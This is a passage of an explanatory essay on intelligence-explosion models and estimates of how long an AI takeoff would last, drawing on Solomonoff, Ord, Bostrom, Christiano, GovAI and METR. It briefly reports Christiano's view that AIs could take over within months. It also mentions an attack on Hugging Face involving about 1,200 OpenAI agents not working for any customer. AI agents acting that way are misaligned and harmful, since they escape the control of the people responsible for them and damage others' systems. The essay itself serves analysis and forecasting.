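He wrote c for the size of the whole community, with the human community as 1, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on artificial researchers:

- dc/dt = Rx: the community grows as fast as money buys new machines.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac: computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. A is about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when c is 1.

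Together these give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The squared term makes growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite at a finite date for any spending above zero. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite in 4.62 years if a year's spending could buy machines equal to the human community at the starting price (R = 1). It would take 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting spending by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the later growth comes from cheaper computing.

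He thought the middle case was the realistic one. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, so that a century's worth of discoveries might arrive in a single year, though he called infinity "a bit high". But the 11 years start when machines already match the whole community of computer scientists, and he allowed about ten years to reach that point from the first machine with roughly human ability. His takeoff therefore lasts about two decades, longer than his reputation as the originator of the speed explosion would suggest.

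The version people usually associate with Solomonoff is simpler and faster. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' working time. Once the researchers are machines, each doubling also doubles their own speed, so the next one takes half as long on the calendar. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents this as Solomonoff's toy model, but the numbers are not in the 1985 essay. Chalmers quotes them from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky.

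The simplest way to make this more realistic is to set a minimum time for a doubling. In the last two columns of the table, that minimum is one month, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Length with no minimum (months) | Finished in month | Length with a one-month minimum | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 times | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
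| 3 | 8 times | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 times | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 times | 0.375 | 47.625 | 1 | 48.5 |

The first five doublings are the same in both cases and take 46.5 months. After that, the version with a minimum doubles once a month, which multiplies speed by 4,096 every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, so speed never becomes infinite. In month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, the version with a minimum has reached 64 times the starting speed.

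For most practical purposes, however, the difference between infinite and exponential growth is small. A millionfold increase requires 20 doublings, which take just under 48 months with no minimum doubling time and 61.5 months with a one-month minimum. The length of the minimum matters much more. The same increase takes 12 years with a six-month minimum and 21 years with a one-year minimum.

The series also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, but Ord points out that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going. Yudkowsky later marked his article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. A more recent version of the argument concerns software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in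 the past, so training runs could keep getting shorter as AI improves.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Economists often describe the feedback loop with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A measures AI capability, k is a constant and r is how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Growth is exponential if r equals 1, slower if r is below 1, and hyperbolic if r is above 1, in which case A becomes infinite at a finite date.

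Ord explains the exponent using a standard model of research, in which progress depends on the amount of research labour, but extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI supplies the labour, better AI means more labour. The exponent is above 1 when the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar condition for a whole economy in which several kinds of research help one another. Estimates of whether AI research meets the condition vary widely.

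Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had studied the same question with even simpler equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed follows Moore's law, but if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, that speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

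Moravec conceded that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its value, so he weakened the assumption. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, because better knowledge gives people both faster computers and more of them, knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. The programmer Hal Finney objected, in a message quoted in the mailing-list reply *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating so many computers and people would waste effort. The objection also applies to Moravec's weaker assumption, since both versions assume that twice the computing power produces knowledge twice as fast.

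Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that growth reaches infinity in a finite time for any exponent above 1. That time is 1/((r − 1)g), where r is the exponent and g is the growth rate at the start. If g is 100 per cent a year, which means a doubling in about eight months, an exponent of 2 gives infinity after one year, an exponent of 1.1 after ten years, and an exponent of 1.01 after a hundred. A model with a mathematical singularity can therefore still describe a transition longer than a human life.

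Moravec also found an equation for super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date, and Ord uses a slightly simpler version, dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and a hundred billion billion after three. The equation would hold if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity grew with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for his double exponential.

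Few equations of this kind produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. A log A does, but A(log A)² already leads to infinity. Ord thinks finite but faster-than-exponential growth becomes the normal case once the model allows for the time each round takes.

### Growth in rounds

An equation like dA/dt = kAʳ assumes that every improvement starts helping immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for people to notice, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

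He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it is always the same, infinity is impossible no matter how much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time shrinks towards some minimum above zero. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

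- The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Two years, one year, six months and so on have this property, since they add up to four years. One year, a half, a third and so on do not.
- The gains are unbounded, so that capability eventually passes every finite level. They don't have to get bigger. Adding 1 every time is enough, and so is adding 1, then a half, then a third.

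Someone who tracked only doubling times could easily mistake a slower process for Yudkowsky's series. If every round takes exactly one year, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then 6, 3 and 1.5. It keeps halving towards zero, but capability never becomes infinite, because there is only one round a year. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round takes.

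The theorem is about whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time, though, so it is a poor guide to how long a transition would take. Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the conditions are. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. The sum of the times is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 and adding only 1/n to capability. The total time is finite and capability still grows without limit, so there is a singularity.

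Suppose both examples start with A = 2 and time is in years. The example without a singularity reaches 2,048 after two rounds, or eighteen months, and the next round takes it past any number with a physical meaning. The example with a singularity takes over 16 years to reach 20 and about a century to reach 2,048, just before it becomes infinite. People living through both would surely mistake the first for the one with the singularity. Ord acknowledges the general problem that his categories depend on what happens as capability approaches infinity, while real systems stop somewhere. He also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If machines made everything happen ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

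### What goes to infinity

These models represent capability as a number, and the choice of measure can create or remove a singularity. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its tasks, and the error rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month. Its accuracy rises steadily from 99 per cent to 100 per cent over ten months. Engineers often measure reliability by the average number of tasks between failures, which rises from 100 to 200 after five months, 1,000 after nine and infinity after ten, although the only change in the tenth month is that the system stops making its few remaining mistakes on those tasks.

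Ord borrows a distinction from physics between an infinity in a description and an infinity in the thing described. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains whatever coordinates they use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long people need. Ord warns that this measure resembles the time between failures. If it became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or inventing anything.

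Replacing a measure with its logarithm is less of a problem. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress can look linear in ratings and exponential in strength. Switching between such scales can therefore change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity, since if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

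In many recent models, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a given amount of computing can do. When A rises, there are more or faster artificial researchers, but not necessarily cleverer ones. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. In Chalmers's terms, it is closer to a speed explosion than an intelligence explosion. Machines might get no better at work whose quality is hard to score, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

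### A fast middle and a plateau

Ord guesses that there is probably a minimum generation time. Some improvements, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds, but they soon run out if the model stays the same. Better training methods take months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but probably not to zero.

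If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, he expects growth to go through four phases:

- **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Machine-speed exponential.** The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability doubles at a new and much faster steady rate.
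- **Plateau.** Progress slows as capability approaches some limit, which might come from physics, from the kind of chip or algorithm in use, or from a lack of training data.

The example with a one-month minimum has the two middle phases, accelerating for 46.5 months and then growing 4,096-fold a year. It has no plateau, so it gives no end date for the transition. Machine-speed growth lasts only about five months if the limit is a thousand times the starting speed, and about two years if it is a billion times. Growth is so fast by then that even a very large error about the limit makes little difference to the transition's total length.

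Ord doesn't estimate how long any of the phases would last, but the phases give the transition something like a beginning and an end, which an exponential curve alone lacks. The transition would start when the growth rate begins to rise and end when progress levels off. People could be in the acceleration phase for years without being able to tell how far it would go, because they can't infer what happens later from growth over a limited period.

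### Adding chance

All these models give a single date for each set of assumptions. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues asked what happens if discoveries arrive at random. They started from the working paper by Alan Chan and others that GovAI summarises, in which AI capability first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. Li and colleagues then treated the process as a smooth curve with the same initial growth rate and calculated that capability would become infinite after 16.65 months.

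In their random version, the wait for the next discovery varies by chance but gets shorter on average as capability rises. The date then depends on how large the discoveries are.

| Each discovery improves capability by | Average time to infinity (months) | Range in 90 per cent of cases (months) | Chance of infinity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost none |
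| 10 per cent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7 per cent |
| 100 per cent (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14 per cent |
| 900 per cent (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20 per cent |

When progress comes from many small discoveries, the random waits between them average out, so the date of the explosion is nearly fixed. When it comes from a few large ones, a single lucky or unlucky wait can change the date by years. Chance does not affect whether the explosion happens in this model, since it is certain if returns to research are above 1 and impossible otherwise.

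Forecasts of the date become more precise in absolute terms as it approaches, but Li and colleagues proved that uncertainty relative to the time remaining never shrinks, even for someone who knows all the model's parameters. If each discovery doubles capability, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and in 90 per cent of cases between 2.1 and 7.1 times. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the 90 per cent range is 10 to 32 months, and when the doubling time has fallen to a week, it is two to seven weeks.

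If governments need twelve months to prepare and want a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, they must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so starting then would already be too late to have that chance.

Recognising the explosion also takes time. Li and colleagues calculated how many discoveries an observer would need to see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential progress, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If each discovery raised capability by 1 per cent, the observer could decide after 6.6 months on average, with about 10 months left. If each discovery doubled capability, the decision would take 17.3 months, with less than two months left. Real observers would do worse, since the calculation assumes that they see every discovery, know the original rate and know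 how strong any acceleration would be.

The returns to research are a bigger source of uncertainty. If they are only just above 1, the wait can be very long, as in the example with an exponent of 1.01. Li and colleagues tried a range of values based on one published estimate. In the cases where an explosion happened, the median wait was 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten.

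These figures show how long a transition would take if certain assumptions held. Li and colleagues say their own results are not forecasts of AI development, and neither are Solomonoff's 11 years or Yudkowsky's four. Several of the assumptions, such as the size of a discovery, don't correspond directly to anything anyone has measured.

Li and colleagues also added a fixed delay between a discovery and its use in research. In that version, any delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite, which agrees with Ord's result about fixed generation times. Growth is still fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system a thousand times as capable as the first would be followed about six months later by one a million times as capable, and about six months after that by one a trillion times as capable.

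## Estimates of how long it would take

Forecasts based on models like these require values for the strength of the feedback and the length of the delays. For most of the debate's history nobody had data on either, so people argued from evolution, economics and earlier technologies. Since about 2025 they have had some data from AI research itself, and the estimates that use it mostly range from under a year to about two years. These estimates use different events as their start and end points, so two estimates of the same length can describe different periods.

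### Bostrom's three speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to compare what people could do in the time available. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A slow takeoff would let governments try a policy, see how it worked and replace it. In a moderate one, governments could react, but mostly through existing institutions. In a fast one, the outcome would depend on what people had prepared beforehand.

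Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable. He described the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). He expected effort to rise steeply, first because investors and governments would spend more on a system close to human level, and then because the system would start to do the work itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low at that stage. Programmers might lack only one key insight. The world might already contain far more hardware than the new program needed, so its owners could run thousands of copies at once. A machine that had just learned to read properly could also read whole libraries very quickly.

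In one of Bostrom's worked examples, a team working at a constant rate doubles a system's capability every 18 months, until the system contributes as much to the research as the team does. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after the system matches the team's contribution, and in the model it becomes infinite at 18 months. The example is therefore a moderate takeoff. Like Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings, it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research.

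### A jump in one place

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued for a still faster takeoff in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expected a single project's AI to go from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else on Earth within hours or weeks. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have reached the Moon. He took this to show that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. He also argued that natural selection didn't become more effective as brains improved, whereas an AI that understood its own code could use each improvement to look for the next.

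Hanson replied that there is probably no small set of insights that makes a mind powerful. In his view, most ability consists of many separate pieces of knowledge, which thousands of people and firms discover, sell to each other and copy. A project that pulled slightly ahead would still depend on the rest of the world for nearly everything it used, and its rivals would soon have its best ideas. A small team outgrowing everyone else combined would be unprecedented in economic history.

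Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how fast growth would be than about where it would happen. Hanson also thinks, based on economic history, that growth could become enormously faster, but he expects this to happen across many trading firms. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, which was fair, since the program could only play Go.

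Hanson seems closer to the truth about how AI has developed up to 2026. It took several companies with enormous budgets, and the lead has passed between them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that now covers events in 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead, and that Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025, after which it caught up. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once a system can do AI research on its own. If the leader then progresses several times faster than its rivals, a lead of a few months could become equivalent to years of work, and nothing seen so far rules that out.

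### Christiano's test

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for whether a takeoff is slow or fast. It is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be by far the fastest economic growth in history. His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is decent at it, and competing firms will use it profitably. He also thought the comparison with chimpanzees was weak, because evolution was never selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI companies are trying to make their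 systems useful at every step, so a sudden leap is less likely.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated probabilities for a narrower question, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent and Christiano about 8 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in the summer of 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, and the question concerned when AI would reach a given level at least as much as whether progress would come in sudden jumps.

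Christiano has since become much more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and believes companies should pause. If world output then doubled within a single year, his test would class the takeoff as fast, because output has not yet come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived and output didn't double for a long time, the test could not classify the takeoff as fast or slow.

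### Ten times faster in 17 months

The most careful recent estimate comes from a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and his co-authors, hosted by GovAI. They measure time from the point when AI systems do all AI research without human help. Their model uses r, the returns to research effort, to express the balance between the growing supply of artificial researchers and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

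They take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and arrived at central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and his co-authors put the averages into this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A. Li and colleagues started from nine doublings in 17 months, a figure that comes from the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. After the nine doublings, progress is ten times as fast as today.

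If every doubling took 4.5 months, like the first, all nine would take about 40 months. The 17 months would therefore contain a little over three years of software progress at today's rate, which may not be enough to reach superintelligence. By the end, however, another three years' worth would take only about four months, even if progress stopped accelerating.

The estimate of r is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent ranges for two of the three subfields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and at those values progress would gradually fade instead of accelerating. Only the third range, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

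The value of λ also looks suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Ord limits λ to 1 in his version of the equation because of this duplication. The figure may reflect growth in computing power over the same years, since Chan and his co-authors warn that historical data mix up the two and probably make r look too high. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17.

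Some errors might go the other way. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a better model as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, though one brilliant researcher might have an idea that a million mediocre ones never would. Economists have tested the equations only on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, not on anything like these growth rates.

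### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns are already included in r, but GovAI lists several other frictions that the 17-month estimate leaves out. There is little evidence on most of them.

**Compute.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If each experiment has to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for both by the same proportion. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough, the obstacle mostly disappears. Companies already extrapolate from very small models, but some improvements barely show up at small scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that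 improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks such cases weaken the feedback only slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to the current scale, but he is guessing about how they measure it.

**Data.** The supply of text on the Internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a machine that knows more than they do. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own successful attempts. This is partly possible in AI research, where an agent can change a training method and measure the result. It is harder in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

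**Hard-to-automate tasks.** If AI does 95 per cent of a job instantly, the job still takes as long as the other 5 per cent. An intelligence explosion could avoid this delay if automation spread quickly enough to the remaining tasks, but nobody has data on which tasks those would be.

A large training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum for what Ord calls generation time. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it, and better algorithms reach the same performance with less training. Chan and his co-authors don't know how much either method can achieve.

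Any of these limits could lengthen the transition without preventing it. If compute held progress to five times today's pace, progress that now takes ten years would take two, however many artificial researchers were available.

### A year, or eighteen months

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size and speed of the explosion. Forethought's summary, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, gives about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, from both better software and more computing power, although all the progress in the explosion would come from software.

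Their model depends on an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Davidson has described as especially speculative. The percentages also leave about a 40 per cent chance of something slower or smaller, such as a burst of progress that soon dies away. Even in the 60 per cent case, AI might not reach superintelligence, depending on how far away superintelligence is when the rapid progress begins.

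The AI Futures Project tries to estimate the full time from AI taking over coding to superintelligence. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the same interval. The Project later allowed for the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms can help, and its predicted takeoffs became somewhat slower.

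*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, they wrote, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or roughly eighteen months instead of twelve. By July, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75 per cent.

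The Project's newest forecast is much more urgent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. AI reaches this level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. The paper also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened on schedule, they would be less than a year apart, but the forecast is mainly about arrival dates. Its closest equivalent to an estimate of the full duration is a simple model by Davidson, in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if software progress can drive further software progress without extra computing power.

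One of their methods kept only the rare simulation runs that matched a speed-up they now think has happened. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given the speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. The method is reasonable if the model basically works, but if the model missed the speed-up because something in it was wrong, the remaining runs may be wrong in the same way. They looked for a fault and reached no firm conclusion.

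### The speed-up at Anthropic

The speed-up figure comes from an investigation of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part, summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The investigators found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. They measured this with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They thought AI was probably the main reason progress was still so fast. Outsiders can't check this very well, because the published report omits most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

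Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' speed. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, and compute did not grow any faster, so methods had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster, so she estimates that labour has to speed up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

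If AI has made researchers ten times as productive and keeps improving, Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under her square rule, making researchers a hundred times as fast would make methods improve only ten times as fast, and new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less convinced than the AI Futures Project and thinks the feedback "could still go either way". He separates it into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the evidence for the first step is much better than it was, but he has barely changed his mind about the second, because progress at twice the usual pace is weak evidence about whether compute would limit it to, say, five times the usual pace.

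nostalgebraist suggests that the doubling instead came from reasoning models, which learn through extensive trial and error to work through a problem before answering, and that these gave Anthropic the same boost in late 2025 that they gave OpenAI in 2024. Nobody thought AI agents had caused the earlier jump, since they weren't good enough at the time. Each company's progress sped up once and then continued at a roughly constant new rate. If that is right, Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, and its rate of progress in 2026 is weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

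### The fall in pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a second piece of evidence, its figures on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it was not trained on. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this loss as a shared measure of progress that companies could use to agree on safety limits.

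In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to a logarithmic measure of loss for 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own code. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

The figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, so they do not show that AI is becoming seven times as capable each year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the gains in those years came from later training, and Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that the measure ignores it. For the same reason, the measure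 may exaggerate the gains of 2026.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer output.

The break may also have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, another thread of forum comments, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and unused computing power almost at once. That would produce a steep fall without AI doing any of the research. The fall should then slow once the backlog is gone, whereas it should continue or get steeper if AI is responsible. Another year of figures from OpenAI would probably show which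 explanation is right.

Even the fitted lines show just one increase in speed, whereas an explosion requires the speed to keep rising. The second line covers only about nine months, which is too short to tell whether the speed kept rising.

### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students, and the remaining five came from other companies and non-profit organisations. The interviewers found participants through conference workshops, personal recommendations and published papers on self-improving AI.

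Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen of the interviews, most often about a shortage of computing power. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Many participants on both sides expected AI to learn to run experiments before it learned to choose good ones.

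Field and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 25 took part, and people already interested in the subject were presumably more likely to accept. Participants explained the split partly by saying that believers leave universities for the companies, that companies have investors to impress, and that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. It's hard to tell from this which group is judging the evidence better.

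The interviews also don't provide an estimate of duration. Participants heard a definition in which each round of improvement is faster than the last and the result is "exponential growth". That definition could fit a transition of three weeks or thirty years. One company researcher rejected the all-or-nothing picture and expected something "much more gradual". The interviews took place before nearly all the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI described above, so some participants may have changed their minds.

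Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on the matter expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. In that case, the public would not see the transition until it was well under way, and might think it much shorter than it was.

### Decades to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. New methods can appear every few months, but adoption moves only as fast as people retrain, firms reorganise and regulators become satisfied that something is safe.

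Their favourite comparison is electricity. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories saw little benefit for about forty years. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with an equally big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, training and managers.

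The estimates in months from GovAI and the AI Futures Project are about how quickly the best AI systems would become more capable, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how quickly society would change. A laboratory could go from automated research to superintelligence in the eighteen months after January 2028, and hospitals could still be working out how to use it in 2050. GovAI accepts that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Christiano's test measures change in society, since output can't double until many firms have changed what they do.

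Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could become vastly more powerful than people with good tools of their own, and they think systems need practical experience in the world to become reliable at most jobs. Both limits would slow the growth of capability as well as adoption. But AI research is the one industry where the people who build the technology are also the first to use it. According to GovAI, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. Factories took decades to make a comparable change. Anthropic's experience is poor evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI, but it suggests that slow adoption elsewhere won't delay the feedback loop itself.

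A superintelligence might also act without waiting for anyone to adopt it, and institutions can set the pace only while AI acts through them. For example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though they were not working for any customer there.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fast | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes to days |
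| Bostrom, moderate | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Months to years |
| Bostrom, slow | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Decades to centuries |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI able to improve itself | AI far smarter than anything else | Hours to weeks |
| Christiano, slow takeoff | Start of a four-year doubling of world output | End of the first one-year doubling | More than four years |
| GovAI | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times as fast as today | About 17 months |
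| Forethought, 60 per cent chance | Full automation of AI research | More than three years of progress made | Under a year |
| Forethought, 20 per cent chance | Full automation of AI research | More than ten years of progress made | Under a year |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, at 65 per cent of that pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About 18 months |
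| Lifland and colleagues, if both dates hold | Superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 | AI better than top experts at nearly everything, before 2028 | Under a year |
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | New AI methods | Transformed economy | Decades |

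## What long-run population and economic growth suggest

Data on AI research come from a handful of companies over a few years, while figures for population and economic output go back thousands of years, although the early ones are mostly informed guesses. Both population and output grew far faster in recent centuries than in ancient times. This could mean that growth has followed a single accelerating curve, which would reach infinity this century, or that history consists of a few long stretches of steady growth separated by jumps to a much faster rate. In the first case, another transformation would build up over decades, but in the second it could emerge within a few years from an economy that looked normal.

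### Friday, 13 November 2026

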